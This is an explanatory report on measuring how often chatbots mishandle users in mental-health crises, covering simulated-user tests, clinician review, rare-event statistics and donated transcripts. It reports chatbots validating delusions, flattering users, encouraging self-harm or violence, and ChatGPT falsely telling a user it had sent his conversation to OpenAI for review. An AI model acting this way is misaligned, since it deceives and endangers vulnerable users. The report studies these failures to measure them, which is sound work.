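Transluce checked its simulated users and graders using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised information about real traffic from OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reports that the two companies scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce the patterns they found, but not the conversations. Transluce then used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real ones. It has published the simulated conversations, personas, rubrics and grades, along with MHUsage, a dataset describing how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health.

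This draws on real usage more than most simulated tests do, and it addresses the problem of unrealistic behaviour. The mix of personas is still unrepresentative, because Transluce deliberately made many of them difficult edge cases. The 36% for the worst of the newest models therefore doesn't estimate how often that model reinforces delusions among real users with psychosis, let alone among all users. But the personas and grades are public, so anyone can recalculate the results with a different mix. MHUsage is an obvious place to look for better weights, though someone would have to decide which real conversations each persona represents.

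Transluce also depended on OpenAI and Anthropic for the patterns. An outsider can't check whether the companies' scans missed certain kinds of conversation, such as ones where the user never mentions being ill.

#### The companies' claims of improvement

Transluce's results strongly support the claim that replies to users in obvious crisis have improved. Transluce is an independent tester, and it gave each model the same simulated users. The fall from at least 69% to at most 36% is also too large to be plausibly explained by chance. If the 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each model variant had about 650, or roughly four with each simulated user. Conversations with the same simulated user probably turn out alike, but a gap of 33 percentage points would be clear even with 100 independent conversations.

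The reduction in reinforced delusions ranges from 48% (69% to 36%) to 98% (82% to 2%), depending on which old and new models are compared, so the results don't confirm any particular percentage. OpenAI's claim of 65% is about two versions of GPT-5 released seven weeks apart, while Transluce's headline comparison covers two generations of models from several companies. Testing the 65% claim would require running the August and October versions against the same simulated users.

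Transluce also differs from OpenAI in counting bad conversations rather than bad replies. A conversation in this test has about 20 messages, half of them from the assistant, and one bad reply may be enough for the whole conversation to fail. If replies failed independently, a failure rate of 75% of conversations would correspond to about 13% of replies, and 36% of conversations to about 4.4% of replies. The same improvement would then be a 52% reduction in bad conversations and a 66% reduction in bad replies. This conversion is only an illustration, because real replies aren't independent: an assistant that has accepted a delusion usually continues to accept it. But it shows that the size of a reported improvement can depend on whether conversations or replies are counted.

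The improvement is also uneven in a way that matters for real users. Axios reports that other researchers have found leading chatbots are getting better at recognising overt signs of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle ones over longer conversations. The invented example above has the same pattern, since the reduction was 81% for a test full of obvious cases and 28% for one full of hints.

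### Ash in tests and in use

Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health app Ash, compared test results with real conversations more directly. In January 2026, its researchers and academic co-authors reported results for Ash on four published test sets and in 20,000 real conversations. The test sets consist of prepared prompts, some with follow-up messages, and don't include a simulated user who reacts to Ash's replies.

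Ash failed on 0.4 to 11.27% of test prompts about suicide and self-harm, depending on the test. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians confirmed no cases in which Ash missed a suicide risk and three in which it missed a mention of self-harm without suicidal intent. That is a failure rate of 0.015%, which is 27 to 750 times lower than the rates in the tests. The two sets of rates measure different things, so this gap doesn't show that the tests greatly exaggerate the danger.

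| | Test prompts | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers tested | Ash's language model alone | The whole app, including a separate risk classifier and a crisis banner |
| What counted as a failure | Mainly harmful or overly direct answers | Neither the model nor the banner offered crisis resources |
| What the rate is a share of | Replies to prompts about suicide or self-harm | All conversations, on any subject |
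| Who decided | A language model | Clinicians, but only for conversations that a language model flagged and the classifier missed |

The difference in denominators could account for most of the gap. Clinicians also read a random 600 of the 20,000 conversations and found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). That suggests the whole set contains about 200 such conversations, so three failures would be a rate of 1.5%, well within the range of the test results. This estimate is rough. The number of risky conversations could plausibly be from about 70 to 440, which would put the failure rate between 0.7% and 4%.

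The researchers give another rate, 3 in 800 or 0.38%, based on flagged conversations. Many of those were probably false alarms, which make the failure rate look lower. Even at the stricter of the researchers' two thresholds, the language model flagged 11 conversations in the random sample, and clinicians confirmed only six.

The two definitions of failure also make the real conversations look better. If Ash agreed with a user that life was hopeless while the banner displayed a hotline number, the conversation would count as a success, although the same reply could fail on a test prompt. Transluce found this mixture of help and harm in newer models. The banner also gives the app a second chance to provide crisis resources. If the model omitted them in 10% of risky conversations, and the classifier independently missed 10% of risky conversations, only 1% would end without crisis resources.

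#### Conversations that clinicians never read

The review could find a failure only if the language model flagged the conversation. The researchers ran this model four times on each conversation. Of the 10,000 conversations from September 2025, two psychologists reviewed those that the model flagged at least once and the classifier missed. A third psychologist settled disagreements. Requiring only one flag produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the researchers required at least three for the 10,000 conversations from December.

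A failure that got one or two flags would therefore have reached the psychologists in September but not in December. The total of three combines results from a more thorough search and a less thorough one, and a fall in confirmed failures from September to December would have been weak evidence of improvement. The researchers did use the September conversations with one or two flags to check what the stricter rule would miss.

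The random sample of 600 conversations is the best safeguard against missed failures, because the clinicians read them without knowing what the language model or the classifier had decided. Six of the conversations were risky, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. From this, the researchers calculate that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed risk. But 0.5% of 20,000 is 100 conversations, about half of the estimated 200 risky ones. Finding no failures in six risky conversations is compatible with a failure rate of up to 46%. The language model had also flagged all six, but its sensitivity could likewise be as low as 54%.

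#### The company and its users

The researchers acknowledge that the users in the study, who had agreed to share their data for research, may differ from other users in how distressed they are and how much they trust the app. Someone hiding a plan for suicide may be less willing to share their data, and their risk may also be harder for Ash to recognise. People who choose a mental-health app also differ from those who use ChatGPT, so even a precise failure rate for Ash would be weak evidence about general assistants.

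Employees of Slingshot AI helped design and write the study, and the company benefits from a finding that its product does better in practice than in tests. The conversations are private, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. However, the researchers explain the change of threshold and warn that their review could miss rare failures, so readers can see how little they can conclude from the headline comparison.

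The study is weak evidence that tests exaggerate real failure rates, but its method of having clinicians review a random sample of conversations is a useful one for other companies to copy. The main obstacle is the number of conversations clinicians would have to read. To show that an assistant fails in fewer than 1% of risky conversations, they would need to review about 300 risky conversations and find no failures. If 1% of all conversations are risky, they would have to read about 30,000 chosen at random to find that many.

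## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of one million. Yet if a billion people each have one conversation a week with an assistant, the failure will happen about 100 times a week. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000. Stratified sampling helps only if a detector can identify the conversations where failures are more likely.

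Researchers have therefore tried to estimate very low rates indirectly. Some extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a test. Others deliberately make the failure more common, then correct their estimate for the increase. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) describes this kind of work as still at an early stage.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A model may answer the same prompt well thousands of times and then badly once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the share of replies to a prompt that show a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. The overall failure rate is the average elicitation probability across all the prompts people send. Very different sets of elicitation probabilities can produce the same overall rate, such as 1 in 10 million.

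| Prompts that can cause the failure | Chance of failure each time | Such prompts in a sample of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Certain | Probably none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 10 million | 1 million |

If only one prompt in 10 million causes the failure, the company has to search for such prompts. If one in 1,000 does, an ordinary sample contains plenty of them, and the company can have the model answer each one many times.

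Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful reply. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each, 74% got at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

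Some of these failures may be false alarms. A grader that wrongly failed one reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. But if the grader's false-alarm rate is the same for every model, false alarms could account for at most the 18% seen with Olmo, so most of Llama's failures are probably real.

Small changes in wording can also greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond when other people word the same question differently.

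### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be from a much smaller test. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability *p* and convert it to a score:

*ψ = −log(−log p)*

A higher score means a riskier prompt. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above *ψ* is close to a straight line once *ψ* is large:

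*log(share above ψ) = aψ + b*

The slope *a* is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* prompts, the riskiest should be near the score that a share of 1/*n* exceed, so the forecast is

*ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a, and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))*

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 then reduces −log₁₀ *p* from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. It should fall to 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, so the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will fail about 1.7% of the time.

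If the riskiest test prompt's elicitation probability had been 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast would have been 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are still sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test.

The method was tested mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic's Claude models. The table compares the method's typical errors with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

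| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the deployment, from 1,000 test prompts | Factor of 20 | Factor of 320 |

For the riskiest prompt, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of 10.

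Most of these tests used the probability of a specific sentence or keyword, because researchers can calculate it without generating replies. In a smaller test with real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error for the riskiest prompt was only a factor of 1.5. But that test used 100 to 500 replies per prompt, too few to measure elicitation probabilities much below 1%.

The simulated deployments were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests, and the prompts in both came from the same source. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, and it might. But going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extending the line twice as far as they did, and in one of their experiments the overestimates grew as the forecasts got longer.

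### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for it. The researcher draws replies from an altered model that fails often, and weights each failing reply by how much less likely the real model is to write it:

*estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over failing replies of [ probability under the real model / probability under the altered model ]*

Suppose the real model goes along with a user's delusion in 10 of every million replies to a certain prompt, openly in 2 and subtly in 8. The table shows two altered models that each fail about half the time.

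| Kind of bad reply | Real model | Altered model A | Weight | Altered model B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agreement | 2 per million | 10% | 0.00002 | 50% | 0.000004 |
| Subtle agreement | 8 per million | 40% | 0.00002 | 0.01% | 0.08 |

With model A, about 500 of 1,000 replies fail, each with a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or 10 per million, which is correct. Finding even 100 failures by sampling the real model would take about 10 million replies.

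With model B, there is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 replies agrees subtly. The estimate is then 2 per million, a fifth of the true rate. If one reply does agree subtly, it has 20,000 times the weight of an open agreement, and the estimate rises to 82 per million, eight times the true rate. If such a reply appeared in the sample taken before an update but not in the one taken after, the company would calculate a 98% reduction even if the update had changed nothing.

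Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula for this error. If the altered model fails with probability *r*, the variance of the estimate, divided by the square of the true rate, is

*(1 − r + χ²) / (N r)*

Here *χ²* measures how unevenly the altered model increases the probabilities of different bad replies. It is zero for model A and about 3,200 for model B. The standard error is 3% of the true rate with model A and 250% with model B.

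Weights are more likely to be uneven when replies are long, because a reply's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios (tokens are words or parts of words). If the altered model is 10% less likely than the real one to choose each token in a 100-token reply, the reply's weight is about 38,000.

A researcher may also get no warning, because in most samples from model B every failing reply has the same small weight and the estimate looks very precise. Yang and colleagues point out that no one can tell from a sample's weights whether the altered model covers the failures missing from that sample.

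### Tests with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on events whose true probabilities they could measure. They gave very small models random strings of text and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice to come next. They altered the distribution of inputs rather than the model. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs.

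Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. On the largest model, the best method was typically off by a factor of about 5, compared with 14 for guessing the same probability every time. However, Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise this step in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that without it, importance-sampling estimates for the rarest events were often zero, because the search never found an input that triggered them.

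Yang and colleagues estimated the probability of similarly rare events in longer outputs by retraining a model to produce those events more often. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct counting, even with retraining included. When each estimate used 128 outputs from GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

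The researchers chose events with reliable reference probabilities, such as the appearance of certain tokens. A bad reply to a suicidal user is much harder to define. The models were also far smaller than the ones people use.

### An unsafe version of the model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful replies. They made an unsafe version of each model by changing its internal activity as it wrote, and blended this version with the original to keep the importance weights from becoming too uneven. They report that the estimates matched direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, and helped most where these were rarest.

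The direct counts used 10,000 replies per prompt. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear only once on average, which is too few for a reliable check. The researchers also left out prompts with a direct count of zero. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which 10,000 replies can't check.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B and got much worse results. The last column gives the standard error from counting failures in the same number of replies.

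| Harmful requests | Direct count, 10,000 replies | Unsafe-version estimate, 1,024 replies | Error | Standard error of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 31% | 19% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 129% | 62% |

In this rerun, the method did worse than counting. But Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and their unsafe version of the model was probably badly tuned, since it failed no more often than the original in the first two categories. The result is stronger evidence that the method depends heavily on tuning than that the method itself is flawed.

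Liu and colleagues also found that the method can underestimate failures if a company widens its definition of failure after collecting samples. In a test with toxic stories, the method's estimate was within 3% of the direct count under the original definition. When they widened the definition of toxic and rescored the same stories, the estimate was 58% too low, because the altered model had rarely written stories that were toxic only under the new definition.

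### RARETRAP and black-box models

Importance sampling requires the probability of each reply under the real model, which outsiders usually can't get for a commercial assistant. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduced RARETRAP, a method that needs only the replies. RARETRAP measures how often a model writes far too much or repeats itself endlessly, not how often the model gives harmful advice.

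1. A separate, smaller model's vocabulary is used to turn random numbers into short strings of tokens. These are the reference prompts.
2. The model under test answers 1,000 of them, and the researchers keep the 10% with the most extreme replies.
3. They make small changes to those prompts and keep only the changes whose replies are still at least as extreme as the cutoff.
4. They repeat this with higher cutoffs until the replies reach the target, and multiply the shares from each stage.

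For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the cutoffs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens. In the final stage, 23.3% of replies reached the target of 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability of reaching the target is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. This estimate required 3,700 replies. A random sample of that size would contain about one reply that reached the target.

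Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on excessive length. They compared RARETRAP with direct counting in four cases, with five runs in each. The average estimate was within the direct count's 95% interval in all four. This is good evidence that the calculation works at those rates, but they do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events. Even the lowest failure rate they estimated for any model, about 1 in 4,300, is high enough to measure by direct counting in a sample of 200,000.

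Writing the reference prompts with a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore say that their figures aren't estimates of prevalence in deployment. Applying the method to mental health would also require a score that rises gradually as replies get worse, since a simple pass or fail can't guide the search toward worse replies.

### Measuring a reduction

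A 65% reduction is a change by a factor of 2.9, but Jones and colleagues' most accurate forecasts in the table above were typically off by a factor of 6. If their errors were independent, the ratio of two such forecasts would typically be off by a factor of about 12. Giving both models the same prompts might cancel some of the error, but as it stands the method could support a claim that a failure has become 1,000 times rarer, not a claim that it has fallen by 65%.

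Importance sampling can be precise enough to detect a reduction in rare failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used it to compare models that all answered more than 99.9% of test questions correctly, and found that their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4, equivalent to a 58% reduction. The standard errors were about 1% of the estimates, for failure rates of roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

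Safety training could still make such a comparison misleading by removing the failures that the altered model produces and leaving the others. In the delusion example, suppose an update eliminates open agreement but not subtle agreement. The true failure rate falls by 20%, from 10 per million to 8. Most samples from altered model B would contain no subtle agreement, so the estimate would usually fall by 100%.

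Importance sampling also doesn't remove the grader's false alarms, because it estimates how often the grader would fail the real model's replies, rightly or wrongly. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10 million and the grader wrongly failed 1 good reply in 100,000, false alarms would outnumber real failures by 100 to 1. However, people can read the flagged replies with the largest weights, which contribute most to the estimate.

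None of these studies compared its estimates with failures counted in live traffic. A company could get closer to the live failure rate by randomly sampling real conversation openings and using importance sampling to estimate how likely each model is to reply badly to each one. This could measure failures that many prompts each cause very occasionally. It would probably still miss a failure that only one prompt in 10 million causes, because the sample is unlikely to include that prompt.

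The company could check importance sampling on a failure that is common enough to count. If the old model gives a bad reply about once in 10,000 times, and the new one does so 65% less often, 1 million replies from each would contain about 100 and 35 failures, enough to measure the reduction directly and compare it with the importance sampling estimate. Agreement would make the method's estimates for rarer failures more credible, though those failures might take forms that the altered model seldom produces.

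## Outside tests, donated transcripts and case reports

People outside the AI companies can't sample real traffic, but they can send an assistant their own prompts, study conversations that users donate, and collect accounts of harm from patients, families and courts. These methods can prove that a failure happens and show what it looks like, but they rarely show how common it is, because outsiders don't know how many similar conversations went well.

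### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o

On 14 October 2025, two weeks before OpenAI announced its 65 to 80% reductions, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave more harmful replies than GPT-4o. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the group sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. It counted 52 harmful replies from GPT-4o and 63 from GPT-5, an increase of 21%.

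That difference could easily be due to chance. If the replies are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 22. Comparing the models prompt by prompt might give a clearer answer, but the rise would be statistically significant only if at least 45 prompts drew harmful replies from both models. Running each prompt 20 times would have shown how much of the gap came from random variation in the models' replies.

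The 99% in Quinn's headline is how often GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue. An example in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* shows why that figure is hard to interpret. After illustrating an extreme diet and warning against it, ChatGPT offered to write a more moderate weight-loss plan. For most people that would be a safer alternative, but for someone with an eating disorder it could be further harmful diet advice.

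### How both sides can be right

The group's result is compatible with OpenAI's because they compared different models. According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, the group tested the GPT-5 that launched in August. OpenAI compared that model with its October successor. The August model could have been worse than GPT-4o, and the October model much better than both. The mismatch between OpenAI's clinician ratings and its production figures is weak evidence that this happened.

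The definition of harm matters too. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that the company had trained GPT-5 to use "safe completion", which can mean giving a partial or general answer. An older model might have refused instead. The campaign group argued that safe completion prevents harm less well than refusal, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Suppose two models answer 100 risky prompts as follows.

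| Reply | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 30 |
| Gives general information only | 0 | 50 |
| Gives dangerous detail | 40 | 20 |

Failures fall by 50% if only dangerous detail counts as a failure, but rise by 75% if anything short of a refusal counts. Which definition is better depends on whether general information helps people hurt themselves or keeps them talking to an assistant that can direct them to help.

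The mix of prompts can have the same effect, for example if a model gets better with suicidal users but worse with requests for diet plans. Product settings can also differ, although Transluce found that, apart from their crisis banners, apps were generally no safer than the API.

Another outside test was more favourable to GPT-5. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI to study heavy ChatGPT users found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The two tests used different prompts and standards, and neither can establish how real users fared.

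### ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, used a better design in 2026. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. It used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

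Even with identical prompts, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new teen features, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model or other safeguards in the same weeks. But the combined effect is what matters to a parent.

The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some protections got worse after the launch. It missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the institute considered warranted. The summary doesn't give the rate before the launch, so this figure alone can't show a change. Robbie Torney, who runs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Dupré that the teen version didn't behave very differently from its predecessor (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

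The dispute with OpenAI was mostly about the alerts that ChatGPT is supposed to send parents. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the 450 test prompts triggered one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. In separate tests on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, conversations of up to an hour produced no alerts.

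OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. This defence is stronger for eating disorders, for which OpenAI added alerts in 2026, than for other dangers, because its parental controls had included some safety alerts since September 2025. OpenAI also said that linking a parent's account can take several hours, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours.

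Alerts are better measured per account than per prompt (two in 450, or 0.4%), because one alert can cover a whole conversation. If all 13 new accounts were working properly and none produced an alert, the chance of an alert on such an account is probably below 21%. If only five had finished linking, the chance could be as high as 45%.

The institute received alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, and inferred that alerts depend on an account's history. But older accounts would also have had more time to finish linking, so the linking delay could explain part of the pattern. Testing new and old accounts a full day after linking would distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, a parent who links an account during a crisis may not receive an alert that evening.

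### Allan Brooks's million words

Donated conversations show what an assistant did over weeks of real use, which tests with short prompts can't. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in the delusion before Google's Gemini helped him out of it, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which are more than a million words long.

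*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a failure that a test of single replies might easily miss. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT claimed it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered.

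Adler also ran classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published for studying emotional conversations. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, the classifiers flagged more than 85% for unwavering agreement and more than 90% for affirming how special he was. These figures describe one conversation, and would be more informative next to the share of messages that the same classifiers flag in ordinary chats, where people also get plenty of agreement.

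The transcripts suggest that such conversations could be detected by counting flagged messages over a long stretch. If the agreement classifier flagged 20% of messages in ordinary chats and 85% in delusional ones, a single flag would be weak evidence. But at least 15 flags in 20 messages would occur in 93% of delusional stretches and, if messages were independent, in only about one ordinary stretch in five million. Messages aren't independent, so false alarms would be much more common than that, but counting flags should still work far better than judging each message alone.

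### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the largest published set of such transcripts. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as the user expressing suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claiming to be conscious. Its labels matched those of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57.

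Two researchers checked every message the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels but only 82 of the 133 violent ones. They didn't search the remaining messages by hand for cases the model had missed.

ChatGPT and the other chatbots often responded poorly to these messages. They discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence in 17% of cases and encouraged it in 33%.

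None of these percentages estimates the failure rate for users in general. People donate their conversations because something went wrong, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. Suppose 1,000 people express suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and it encourages 10 of them. If eight of those 10 donate their logs, along with 32 of the other 990, the failure rate among donors is 20%, while the rate among all 1,000 is 1%.

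Because of how the conversations were selected, they also can't be used to compare models. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations and GPT-5 for 12%, but GPT-4o had been available for much longer. Moore and colleagues say they have too little data to conclude that the two models differ.

### New models in old conversations

A biased collection can still support a fair comparison if several models respond to the same material. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models 589 conversation histories from 18 of these donors and graded each model's next reply. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of problem. "Delusional" includes endorsing a delusion and claiming to be conscious, and "relationship" includes expressing romantic interest in the user.

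| | Delusional | Sycophantic | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies, mostly GPT-4o | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% |

GPT-5.4 gave 82% fewer delusional replies than the original chatbot, and 69% fewer than GPT-4o gave when it was rerun. The second comparison is fairer because the researchers had picked conversations in which the original chatbot misbehaved, and rerunning GPT-4o corrects for regression to the mean. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and its memory of other chats, and these may have made the original replies worse.

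The 69% reduction is close to OpenAI's 65%, but it covers a different pair of models and a much longer period. Progress also wasn't steady. The older GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, less often than GPT-4o, so part of GPT-5.4's improvement only made up for GPT-4o's worse performance.

The comparison may still favour newer models, since GPT-4o wrote most of the conversations that the researchers selected for bad behaviour. The grader's accuracy is also uncertain, because DelusionEval used GPT-5.1 to grade the replies but reports agreement figures that match those of the earlier study, which used a Gemini model. If GPT-5.1 is more lenient towards another OpenAI model's style, the true reduction is smaller than measured.

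Most of the test used conversation histories of about 20 messages or fewer. With another 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI has acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long conversations. A reduction in failures measured in short conversations may therefore overstate the improvement for people who, like Brooks, have long ones.

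### Patients and families

Transcripts rarely show what happened to the user afterwards. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts of harm that people had submitted to the Human Line Project's website. About half came from the users and half from people who knew them. Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts. In 50 of those, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Common consequences included isolation, the end of a relationship, hospital admission and job loss, and four accounts described a death by suicide.

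Accounts from relatives and others described social isolation more often than users' own accounts did, by 54 percentage points, and loss of insight more often by 38 points. Someone in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, but relatives may also be more likely to report the most dramatic cases. The researchers couldn't verify diagnoses, and they say their study doesn't estimate prevalence or cause.

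Numbers of reports are also a poor measure of change, because

*reports = people harmed × share of them who report it*

If the number of people harmed halved while press coverage tripled the share who came forward, reports would rise by 50%.

These studies also have overlapping sources. The Human Line Project supplied the accounts and some of the chat logs, and DelusionEval reused those logs. The same person could appear in all three studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

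Health records avoid some of this selection because a researcher can search the notes of every patient in a clinic. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which Olsen and colleagues searched a large set of psychiatric notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such a search has a denominator, but it is the number of psychiatric patients, not the number of chatbot users. The search also misses anyone whose clinician never asked about chatbots and people who never saw a clinician. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a suicide that such a search might have missed.

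### Lawsuits and accounts from inside OpenAI

A lawsuit can reveal records that researchers never see. Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. PolitiFact quoted court records in which ChatGPT told Raine that his brother had met only the version of him that Raine let people see, while ChatGPT had "seen it all".

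According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's automated system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20. The choice of threshold therefore changes the number of messages counted as risky by a factor of 16. If the complaint is accurate, the detector worked and the failure came afterwards. The figures don't show how many other users had similar scores, which OpenAI would need to know to decide when a person should step in. Plaintiffs also choose which records to emphasise, and the cases that reach court are among the worst.

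The *New York Times* investigation, also carried in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, found that OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, and did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress. This is consistent with the complaint, because software can score messages without anyone reading them. But it means OpenAI probably had no running count of these conversations in early 2025, and would have to reconstruct one from stored chats to measure how much has changed since.

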